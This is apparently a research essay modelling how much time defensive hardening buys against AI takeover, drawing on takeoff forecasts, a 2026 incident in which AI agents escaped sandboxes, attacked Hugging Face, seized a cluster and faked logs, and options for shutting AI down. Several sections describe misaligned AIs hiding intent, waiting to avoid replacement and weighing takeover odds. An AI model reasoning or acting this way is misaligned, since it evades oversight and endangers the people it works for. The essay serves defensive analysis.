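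Adaptation, as Bernardi and colleagues use the term, takes the spread of AI as given, so a country can adapt successfully and still become easier to take over. If new defences raise the threshold by two points while wider access for AI lowers it by three, the country has adapted but its threshold is one point lower. A useful measure would therefore record what access AI systems have as well as what defences people have built. For instance, a regulator could track each year how many grid operators let an AI change settings without human approval.

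Money for resilience has begun to appear. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to two causes, health and AI resilience. It compared the resilience work to the cybersecurity industry that protects hospitals, banks and power grids. It did not say how it would divide the money. Even a small part of $25 billion could pay for a lot of secure software and many disease sensors. But grants have less influence over AI systems' permissions, because each organisation decides for itself how much access to give the AI it uses, and restricting that access usually takes time and money.

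## How much time a higher threshold buys under fast and moderate takeoff

If hardening raises the takeover threshold, the time it adds depends on how fast AI capability grows from the old threshold to the new one. That growth has probably sped up in the past year. A defence that would have held for five years at the pace of 2024 and most of 2025 might now hold for less than three, and for much less if progress keeps accelerating.

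### From doublings to months

Take a scale on which progress comes in doublings, such as the length of task an AI can complete. Suppose hardening raises the threshold by n doublings. The first doubling takes a time T, and each later one takes q times as long as the one before. The time gained is the sum of these steps:

T + Tq + Tq² + … + Tqⁿ⁻¹ = T(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

If q is 1, every doubling takes equally long and the gain is nT. If q is below 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the gain can't exceed T/(1 − q), however many doublings the defences add. If q is above 1, each doubling adds more time than the last.

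The values of T and q in this table are illustrative.

| First doubling (T) | q | Gain from 5 doublings | Gain from 10 doublings | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 | 44.6 months | 155.8 months | none |
| 6 months | 1 | 30 months | 60 months | none |
| 6 months | 0.7 | 16.6 months | 19.4 months | 20 months |
| 1 month | 1 | 5 months | 10 months | none |
| 1 month | 0.7 | 2.8 months | 3.2 months | 3.3 months |

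If the first doubling of capability takes six months, going from five doublings of hardening to ten adds more than nine years when each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last (q = 1.2), but less than three months when each takes 0.7 times as long (q = 0.7). When progress is accelerating, as in the second case, most of the benefit comes from the first few doublings. The first two add 10.2 months, about half of the maximum delay that hardening could provide. In that case, much stronger defences would be worth the extra cost mainly if they ruled out a takeover.

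Many defensive projects would raise the threshold by less than one doubling. In the earlier example with three routes, tripling the requirement on the easiest route raised the overall threshold by about half a doubling. With q at 0.7, that would add about three months if the first doubling took six months, and about 16 days if it took one month.

### Where the old threshold lies

The two rows of the table with q = 0.7 could describe the same takeoff at different stages, even though one looks moderate and the other fast. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long, the sixth takes one month. Raising the threshold by five doublings then adds 16.6 months if the old threshold lies at the start of this acceleration, but only 2.8 months if the old threshold lies five doublings further up.

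A sudden change of pace has a similar effect. Suppose each doubling takes six months until AI can do most AI research, after which the next takes one month and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. Hardening that raises the threshold by five doublings then adds 30 months if the new threshold is still below the point where the pace changes, and at most 2.8 months if the old threshold is already at or above it. If the old threshold is two doublings below that point, the gain is 14.2 months, 12 of them from the two slow doublings.

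The value of a defence can vary more than tenfold depending on the old threshold, which nobody knows. Estimates of when an AI could take over are more than a decade apart. Mowshowitz (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks a takeover could be possible within 6 to 12 months. In an interview recorded in July, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world and at least double the speed of science. His 80% range ran from about three years to more than a century.

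Christiano's date falls close to forecasts of when AI will automate its own development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" some time in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down a lot. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. If both forecasts are right, hardening would have to gain time while AI is improving rapidly. If Ord is right, there may be years of slower progress in which five doublings of hardening could gain a lot of time.

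### How fast AI is improving now

The best evidence on the current pace comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work with internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, and on about fifteen interviews. METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

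The formula works for any series of equal steps, so it applies to index points as well as doublings. If one step is the progress that Anthropic's models made in a year at the earlier rate, it takes about 6.3 months at 1.9 times that rate. Raising the threshold by five such steps would have added five years at the earlier rate and now adds about 32 months, or between 21 and 40 months across METR's interval. If each step also took 0.7 times as long as the one before (an illustrative figure), the gain would be about 17 months.

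METR's figure depends on how one analyses the data. Other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be of little use for judging messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case.

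Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and that its rate did not otherwise change. Models that Anthropic had not released make that argument hard to maintain. People outside the companies may therefore notice an acceleration late, after some of the time gained by hardening has passed.

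Capabilities had probably accelerated earlier too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares how well several curves, including straight lines, predict held-out data. Three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's 1.9 may be in addition to part of that earlier increase, because its baseline period includes the first of these models.

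The cause of an acceleration matters as much as its size. A new training method might double the pace once, which would lower T but leave q at 1. If AI speeds up research and the resulting models speed it up further, q could stay below 1 for some time. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably contributed more in late 2025.

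*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI automation as a plausible cause. In a securities filing, the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" that standard. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, adds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, which assumes that q stays well below 1.

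### Whether faster progress feeds on itself

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled this feedback for the research organisation Forethought in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates even without more chips. Their model starts when AI can fully automate AI research. They estimate about a 60% chance that the explosion produces more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it produces more than ten years of progress in one year. If the old threshold lay near the start of the explosion, hardening that would have gained three years at the recent pace of progress would therefore probably gain less than one.

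The model's returns parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when researchers double the total research ever done. With a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so:

q = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

At r = 1 the extra difficulty and the extra researchers cancel out, and q is 1. Any r above 1 gives a q below 1. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a middle value of 1.2. They also assumed that full automation would initially multiply the pace of software progress by 2 to 32, with a middle value of 8.

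These estimates fit the formula if the takeover threshold is a level of effective compute. By one estimate, software efficiency has recently tripled every year, or doubled every 7.6 months. Dividing 7.6 months by the initial speed-up gives T. The table shows how long AI would then take to increase effective compute 32-fold, which is five doublings. Davidson and Houlden did not do this calculation, which assumes that r and the number of chips stay constant.

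| Initial speed-up | r | T | q | Gain from 5 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.8 months | 2.8 | 31 years |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 months | 0.89 | 3.8 months |
| 32 | 3.6 | 0.24 months | 0.61 | 17 days |

The top and bottom rows combine extremes, so both are unlikely, and in the top row more chips would arrive long before the 31 years had passed. The middle row is more informative. Its r of 1.2 is only slightly above break-even, yet the higher threshold adds less than four months, mostly because the first doubling takes only about four weeks. Hardening may therefore add very little time after full automation, even if the feedback is weak.

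Recent data suggest that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that each extra ECI point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for AI progress to keep accelerating after human researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents arrived, based on reported speed-ups among AI engineers.

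This gives a rough value for q. At break-even, a 15% gain in productivity just offsets the added difficulty of the next point. If the gain is only 9% and progress is proportional to productivity, each point takes 1.15 ÷ 1.09 times as long as the last, or about 5% longer. If the first point took a month, ten points of hardening would add about 13 months, compared with ten months if every point took a month.

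That is not a forecast, because outside inputs are growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that the total number of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year. Progress can accelerate even if it would slow without new chips, so METR's finding does not contradict theirs. They also see ample evidence that the 9% figure has been rising. They published in September, seven weeks before METR's assessment, and a new calculation might well give a higher figure.

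*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same break-even point with a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the reproduction number of a disease. Self-improvement amplifies itself when this number exceeds 1, meaning that gains in research ability outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. According to the paper, the number does not pass 1 at any particular level of intelligence. It could therefore do so below or above the takeover threshold, and more chips or better research tools could cause it to without changing how intelligent an AI must be to take over.

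In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that METR's findings made him think an intelligence explosion is more likely, but only moderately. He divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models do more research labour, more labour increases overall research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. On the second, he argues that a twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but that a shortage could still appear later because researchers need chips for experiments. He changed his view less on the third stage, because some of the recent progress came from methods such as reinforcement learning and not from extra effort.

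Davidson updated much more towards AI automating its own development soon. In a revised version six days later, Davidson complained that many people do not realise the evidence bears on both questions. Earlier automation leaves less time to build defences, and an explosion shortens the extra time those defences provide once AI reaches the old threshold.

Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he considers one credible. He describes a gradual process in which AI takes over coding and simple experiments first, and says that coding may not be what limits progress. Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run, notice which conceptual problems matter and invent new architectures, and he had not seen AI do these things. Even if AI could do all of this, progress might level off as problems became more complex. He gave the interview four months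 before METR published its assessment, which found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

Ord's argument is strongest for abilities that are hard to practise and check. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction between "narrow" abilities that improve AI research and "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. They think acceleration could be confined to tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of coding and mathematics. Hacking is probably such a task, since an attacker usually knows whether it has got in, but winning a politician's trust over several years is not. The same number of doublings could therefore add much less time on a cyber route than on a political one, and the route on which AI advances fastest would limit the overall threshold.

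### What forecasts of takeoff imply

Kokotajlo and Lifland's AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts several times a year. Its AI Futures Model originally extrapolated METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AIs can complete. In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) shortened his estimate of that length's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

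The four-month doubling time for the length of coding tasks AI can complete is one of the few published estimates that can be used directly as T in the formula. A takeover would involve more than coding, but if the threshold depended on the length of coding tasks, raising it by five doublings would add 20 months at a steady four months each, down from 27.5 months under the previous estimate. If each doubling took 0.7 times as long as the one before (q = 0.7), the gain would be 11 months.

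In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) distrust task length as a guide because it is unclear what length would amount to full automation of coding, and because people disagree about whether the trend will steepen. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speedup, since an AI that leaves engineers as fast as before contributes nothing, and track how long the remainder takes to double. Going from 1.5 times normal speed to twice normal speed is therefore a doubling, from 0.5 to 1.

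The project's forecasts have changed a lot in a year. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. After METR's assessment, the team forecast 2027. Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's figures as showing that AI already speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which they say puts the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

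Those arrival dates don't show how quickly AI would improve afterwards. As a rough guide, *AI 2027* depicts about a year between fully automated coding and superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that, by February 2026, progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the same stretch would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they revised the figure to about 75%.

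Hardening cannot gain more time than takeoff lasts, whatever T and q are, if the old threshold is at least the level of the best human AI researchers and the new one is no higher than superintelligence. Takeoff lasts four months in *AI 2027*, and would last five or six at 65% to 75% of that scenario's pace. Hardening could gain more time only if the old threshold were low enough for AI to reach it before takeoff, or if the new one were higher than the level of an early superintelligence.

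### How far software can improve

No technology can keep doubling forever, so Davidson and Houlden assumed that after AI automates research, software could improve by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion, or about 20 to 53 doublings, before reaching its limit. Davidson asked various people how AI might become more efficient than the human brain, and by how much, then had reviewers check the results. He called the estimates especially speculative.

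In the comments, he accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than their model allowed, which would make dramatic explosions more likely. Lukas Finnveden had made a similar point. Davidson had allowed for fundamental improvements beyond the ones he had listed, partly at a reviewer's suggestion, because he did not want to bias the estimate in the conservative direction.

This dispute matters less for hardening than one might expect. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and r is 1.2 until software reaches its limit. AI would reach a millionfold limit, after 20 doublings, in about 8.3 months. It would reach a limit of ten thousand trillion, after 53 doublings, in about 9.1 months. The higher limit would make the final AI far more capable but add less than a month to the climb. A limit would help people much more if it lay only a few doublings above the old threshold, because hardening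 might then put a takeover out of reach. It would also help if returns began to fall long before software reached the limit, since q would then rise above 1 early in the climb.

### A six-month lead and the time it takes to build

Acceleration also changes the value of a lead. Kokotajlo expects defenders six months behind to lose, perhaps because a misaligned AI in the lead thinks of a strategy they missed or sabotages their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, even during an intelligence explosion. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of alignment to delay a company by more than three months.

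The formula shows why a six-month lag could be too long. If every doubling takes six months, a defender six months behind always lags by one doubling. If the first doubling takes six months but each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the lag is still one doubling when the leader completes its first, but almost three when the leader completes its fifth. If the first doubling takes only a month, the leader's whole series of doublings takes 3.3 months and ends before the defender has started. Ord likewise argues that a company that starts a year behind stays about a year behind if progress is steady, but that a sharp acceleration could effectively put the leader many years ahead.

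Davidson thinks an AI would need years to build physical infrastructure, which would add a delay that does not depend on q. Suppose hardening raises the threshold by five doublings and also forces the AI to build its own factories before it can win. If the doublings take 2.8 months and construction takes another two years, the total gain is almost 27 months. In a fast takeoff, defences that force an AI to do slow physical work could therefore add far more time than defences that only require it to be more intelligent.

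But a superintelligence might build quickly. Buterin accepted this for the sake of argument and replied that fast building would help defenders too. If the strongest AI can cover the world's forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, he wrote, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings by then. His argument holds only if the second-strongest AI is on humanity's side and free to act, which Kokotajlo doubts.

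Ord suggests that a lack of experience could also cause delay. He compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. It might have more raw ability than any human and still lack the relationships, trust and knowledge of unusual situations needed to run a large company. He thinks it could take between six months and 20 years to catch up, depending on the job. Many copies could pool what they learn and practise in simulations, but they could not gain experience of events that have not happened yet.

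These delays support the case for hardening only if they come before people lose control. In *AI 2027*, people help build the robot economy and have probably lost control well before it is complete. Davidson's point therefore applies strongly to an AI that has to win by force while people resist, but only weakly to one that first persuades governments to hand it the factories.

### Defences that need repeated review

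Takeoff speed also limits how often people can update their defences. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that security experts would have to re-evaluate their safeguards repeatedly and thoroughly as AI improved. Otto Barten, who runs the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, objected in a commentary on their paper that this could take years, much too long for a fast or even a medium-speed takeoff. He thinks people would have to plan much further ahead than the paper proposes, though he considers a fast takeoff far from guaranteed.

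As a rough example, suppose a full review takes a year and leads to repairs that raise the threshold by two doublings. If AI capability doubles every six months, annual reviews just about keep up. If it doubles every month, each review takes twelve months but delays AI from reaching the threshold by only two. In the accelerating case, with a first doubling of six months and q at 0.7, AI gains about 2.6 doublings during the first review and, according to the formula, passes any finite threshold before the second review ends.

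AI could help people review faster, though human effort may still limit the pace. Barten's objection is strongest for software, where each new model may find flaws that the last one missed. It is weaker for equipment that works for decades after installation, such as an air filter or a hand-operated valve, provided people finish installing it before takeoff begins.

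## Whether the extra time would be used

A defence that delays a takeover is useful only if people use the extra time to prevent it. Suppose an AI could have taken over in January, but hardening delays this until December, and people need six months to confirm a warning, agree on a response and carry it out. If the warning comes in March, they finish in September with three months to spare, but if it comes in August, they don't finish until February, two months too late.

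### An AI that waits

A misaligned AI may give no warning. If it understands society's defences, it can work out that a takeover attempt would fail, behave well and wait until it is stronger. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 holds off from a coup for this reason. AI would appear safe during the months that hardening adds. If the first warning is the takeover itself, society has no time to respond, however high hardening raises the threshold for takeover.

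Hardening might even make warnings rarer. AIs are more likely to attempt an early takeover of a poorly defended society, and some of those attempts would fail and alarm people. Good defences deter such attempts, which is safer at the time but leaves people with less evidence that anything is wrong.

Much of the useful work can be done before any AI has misbehaved. Researchers can study alignment and read models' reasoning for signs of a plan, and power companies can install manual switches. But it is hardest to get money for this work while every visible AI is behaving well.

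A second reply is that waiting is dangerous for the AI, because developers keep retraining and replacing their models. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a scenario in which a misaligned AI would have to solve the alignment problem in secret to make sure its successor shared its goals. The AI decides this is too risky and flees instead. Its developers find out, and several alarmed employees tell the public. Gruetzemacher also thinks an AI expecting replacement might take significant risks if hardening had removed the easiest routes to takeover.

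An AI would risk little by waiting in a fast takeoff, because the wait would be short. Suppose, for illustration, that each month there is a 5% chance that developers replace the AI with one that has different goals. In the previous section, five doublings of hardening gained 16.6 months in one accelerating case and 2.8 months in a faster one. The AI would have a 43% chance of avoiding replacement during the longer wait and an 87% chance during the shorter one.

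Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of taking over today and would have a 60% chance once it was stronger. If it had to wait 16.6 months, its overall chance would be about 26% (43% of 60%), so it would do better to wait. If it had to wait five years, its chance would fall to about 3%, so it would do better to try now. That attempt would probably fail and give people their warning, but there is a 10% chance that they would lose control.

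Rivals add to the pressure because another company's AI might catch up, move first or expose the plan, though two misaligned AIs might also cooperate. Replacing one misaligned AI does not help people much if the next is misaligned too. Agent-4 deals with the risk of being replaced by designing its successor, Agent-5, so the second reply is only as strong as people's control over the training of each new model.

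### Withdrawing a model

Taking a model off the market is the mildest response to a warning. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). The models returned 19 days later.

The case shows that a government can override a leading AI company's commercial interests with powers it already has. An executive order issued the same month called only for a voluntary framework for government access to new models, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. A government that saw signs of a takeover attempt might not have to wait for a new law.

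But the company complied with the department's order. A misaligned AI might have copied itself elsewhere before the order arrived. A developer can also keep running a model internally after withdrawing it from customers, unless the order forbids that too, and in *AI 2027* the crucial events happen inside the developer. And the case doesn't show that 19 days would be long enough to find and fix a dangerous flaw.

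### The July break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face is a better test of how quickly people notice AI agents that are already misbehaving. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The attack times come from Hugging Face's own account, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

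| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents during training | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | In late May, an OpenAI team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to an internal software store | |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the store, then set up a new message board | OpenAI opened a security incident and rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the old board |
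| 9–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off network access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert went off, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and said so publicly |
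| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the family of models responsible, including a version it had at first missed |

OpenAI took 68 days to get from the first note to the alert that led it to the culprits, but only ten more to shut down the last known version of the models. Some staff had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did not know that its own agents were the attackers.

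The agents were much faster. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. On 19 July, just over two hours after reading a store of secret credentials, the agents took over part of the infrastructure that was testing them, as noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* recounts from OpenAI's report.

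OpenAI already had software that monitored models' reasoning during many training runs, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI already knew about the breach when it improved the monitoring. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants shutdowns in severe cases to be fully automatic.

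Half an hour would have been fast enough in July. The new rule would do nothing, though, against an AI whose reasoning looked innocent.

Hugging Face responded faster than OpenAI, partly because it used AI itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI models sorted through its security alerts and flagged the intrusion, which took place over a weekend. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days. The disclosure also reports that commercial models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to use an open-weight model on its own computers. Defenders could avoid that delay by choosing and testing such a model in advance.

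METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the middle of the incident, mostly events between 7 and 13 July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment on 12 July. According to noze, they think an outside process ended those runs. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until eight days later, so the timing was probably luck rather than a response to the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI has investigated the events of 19 July.

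The incident is worrying as evidence about a takeover attempt because OpenAI took more than two months to understand what was happening, even though these agents were easy to catch. An AI that was trying to hide would presumably have had longer. The agents crashed a service and discussed their plans on a shared board. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they did experiment with faking the records of their own actions. Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

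Stopping the agents was also easier than stopping a takeover would be. They ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could switch them off once it understood the problem. According to an OpenAI researcher cited by noze, the cluster they seized was separate from the machines that give access to the models themselves. The steps OpenAI took that month would not have stopped an AI with copies running in other countries.

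The incident also bears on the patience objection, because these agents did not wait until they could succeed safely. This suggests that weaker systems may give warnings before patient ones arrive. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, was less reassured. Writing in a personal capacity on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she called the break-in a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". She has also said that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, which readers disputed. If future models learn to avoid behaviour that gets them caught, any later warnings could be less useful than July's.

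### Halting development and improving alignment

OpenAI acted on its warning by pausing reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for the latest models it meant to release, and by moving staff to security and alignment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed the release of Astra. By 26 August, more than five weeks after the alert, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

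A company can therefore stop some of its own work within days and keep it stopped for weeks, at considerable cost, but this does not stop its competitors. Axios also reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing, so the company that paused was not the only one with the problem. Halting development everywhere would require governments to agree and to check on one another, and no case from 2026 shows how long that would take.

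Improving alignment probably takes longest. OpenAI responded to the incident by building training tasks that reward models for stopping when a task is impossible and for distrusting instructions from other agents. It can make such changes within months, but proving that they work on a much more capable model may take longer. Amodei hopes that one or two extra years of alignment research would achieve a great deal. The 16.6 months in the slower example falls within that range, but 2.8 months would hardly be enough to run and check a few experiments.

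In a fast takeoff, the extra time would mostly be useful for responses that people had prepared in advance. In a moderate one, people might also have time to learn something new about alignment and use it.

### Cutting networks and power

If an AI has spread beyond its developer, people may have to shut down what it runs on. Gruetzemacher sorts such measures into three classes by how much they disrupt society. Class 0 affects at most one data centre and does not seriously disrupt infrastructure. Class 1 includes shutting down whole cloud regions, cutting network connections and disabling robots. Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of power and industry, which would probably harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care.

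The step up from Class 0 is likely to be large, since an AI that has escaped one data centre has probably spread to more than two or three others. Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance. For an accident, such as trading agents that drive one another out of control, he favours automatic circuit breakers like those that halt a stock market during a crash. They are quick to trigger and easy to reset. Against an AI working to keep control, he proposes steps of increasing severity, each staying in place until people confirm that the threat is gone.

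Gruetzemacher wants extremely strong confirmation and approval at the highest political level before a Class 2 shutdown, the most drastic class. He accepts that such confirmation may be impossible to get quickly, and suggests that operators might need standing instructions to shut down if they cannot reach anyone in charge.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise on this kind of uncertainty, in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack. RAND scripted the exercise so that participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only after about a week of game time. A similar delay occurred in a real incident in July, when about a week passed between Hugging Face cutting off its attackers and OpenAI finding evidence of whose agents they were.

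Stix and colleagues write that officials have no agreed definition of loss of control, which is another source of delay. Without one, officials could miss an early sign, or raise the alarm over something minor and find it harder to persuade people next time. The playbook recommends emergency plans that are easy to put into effect.

### Whether leaders would order a shutdown

A leader who has a plan might still refuse to use it. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know society can survive it. He therefore wants governments to prepare for the harm their own response would cause, starting with food supplies, then medicines and backup power. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he says no state has acted on their findings.

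Suppose a leader counts a takeover as a loss of 100 and a national shutdown as a loss of 20, and is certain the shutdown would work. Ordering it makes sense only if the chance that the threat is real exceeds 20%. If stored food and backup power reduced the loss from a shutdown to 2, that threshold would fall to 2%. If the shutdown had only a 50% chance of working, the thresholds would be 40% and 4%.

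A lower bar would let leaders order a shutdown sooner. If investigators initially see a 1% chance that a takeover is under way, and their estimate doubles every week as evidence comes in, it reaches 2% after one week but doesn't reach 20% until the fifth. Preparation that lowered the bar from 20% to 2% would then bring the order forward by more than three weeks, which in a fast takeoff could be as valuable as a good deal of hardening. Preparation might also discourage an attempt, because an AI has more reason to fear a shutdown that leaders would be willing to order.

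The shutdown alone would not be enough. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI could hide dormant copies on people's devices, along with a program that activates them when the news suggests restrictions are ending. People would have to find and remove those copies before restoring everything, while the damage from the shutdown mounted. They could bring back power but leave networks off, or replace the equipment entirely. He doubts anyone would replace it all unless the disaster had already come close to threatening humanity's existence.

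### Three last resorts

Vermeer's doubts about stopping an AI that has already spread around the world come from studying three options that the United States could use alone and at short notice.

The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics an AI depends on. Vermeer estimates that a strong pulse over 10% of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, and nobody can know the real effect without trying it. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Even if they didn't, the pulse could wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to keep fighting.

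The second option is to shut down the internet, which engineers designed to have no single point of failure. The United States has one advantage, because 9 of the 12 organisations that run the top level of the internet's address system have their headquarters there. If all 12 stopped, most address lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies had expired, but a capable AI could keep its own list of addresses. Physically disconnecting 10 to 20 of the largest exchange points and some important undersea cables might disrupt most traffic, but not all of it, since there are more than a thousand exchange points, hundreds of cables, and many satellites and private links. Any of these measures might contain the AI, but people would then have to hunt it down without the internet.

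The third option is to fight the AI with other software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread rapidly and use up the computing power the AI needs, and a "hunter/killer AI" that would find and delete it. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they do not exist yet. A hunter under tight human control might lose to an AI without such limits, while a hunter without that control could become a problem itself. The hunter's main advantage would be open access to whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power.

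Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and anything that needed lengthy coordination with other countries. His results therefore show that a country that waits for a global emergency to start planning has poor options, not that every response would fail. He concludes that governments could have other options if they coordinated before a crisis, including rapid local and national responses with less collateral damage. They could use the extra time from hardening to do this, and a misaligned AI could not stop them just by behaving well.

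## Models that combine the threshold, takeoff and response

Hardening helps when it buys enough time for a response that would otherwise have come too late. How often that happens depends on how far a defence raises the takeover threshold, how quickly AI reaches the new threshold, and how long people take to respond. No published model appears to combine all three for an AI takeover, but a short formula covers the last step and shows which guesses matter.

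### The chance of responding in time

Let W be the response window without hardening, and D the extra time that hardening adds. Nobody knows in advance how long a response will take, so let F(t) be the probability that people finish it within t months of the first usable warning. Hardening then raises the chance of responding in time by:

F(W + D) − F(W)

Suppose the response time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 12 months, so an unfinished response has the same chance of finishing in the next month however long it has already taken. F(t) is then 1 − e^(−t/12). The values of D below are the gains given earlier for five doublings of hardening when progress accelerates. All the inputs are illustrative.

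In the fast case, W is 3 months and D is 2.8, and the chance of responding in time rises by 16 percentage points, from 22% to 38%. In the moderate case, W is 12 months and D is 16.6, and the chance rises by 28 points, from 63% to 91%.

Real responses include steps that nobody can skip, such as confirming the warning and getting officials to agree. If those steps take a fixed six months before the exponential part begins, hardening gains nothing in the fast case, because the whole window is only 5.8 months. In the moderate case, the gain grows to about 45 percentage points, because the delay makes people less likely to finish within the original 12 months (39% instead of 63%) and so leaves more failures for hardening to prevent.

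| Time a response takes | Gain in the fast case | Gain in the moderate case |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months on average | 16 points | 28 points |
| A fixed 6 months, then 12 on average | 0 | 45 |
| 36 months on average | 7 | 26 |
| 3 months on average | 22 | 2 |

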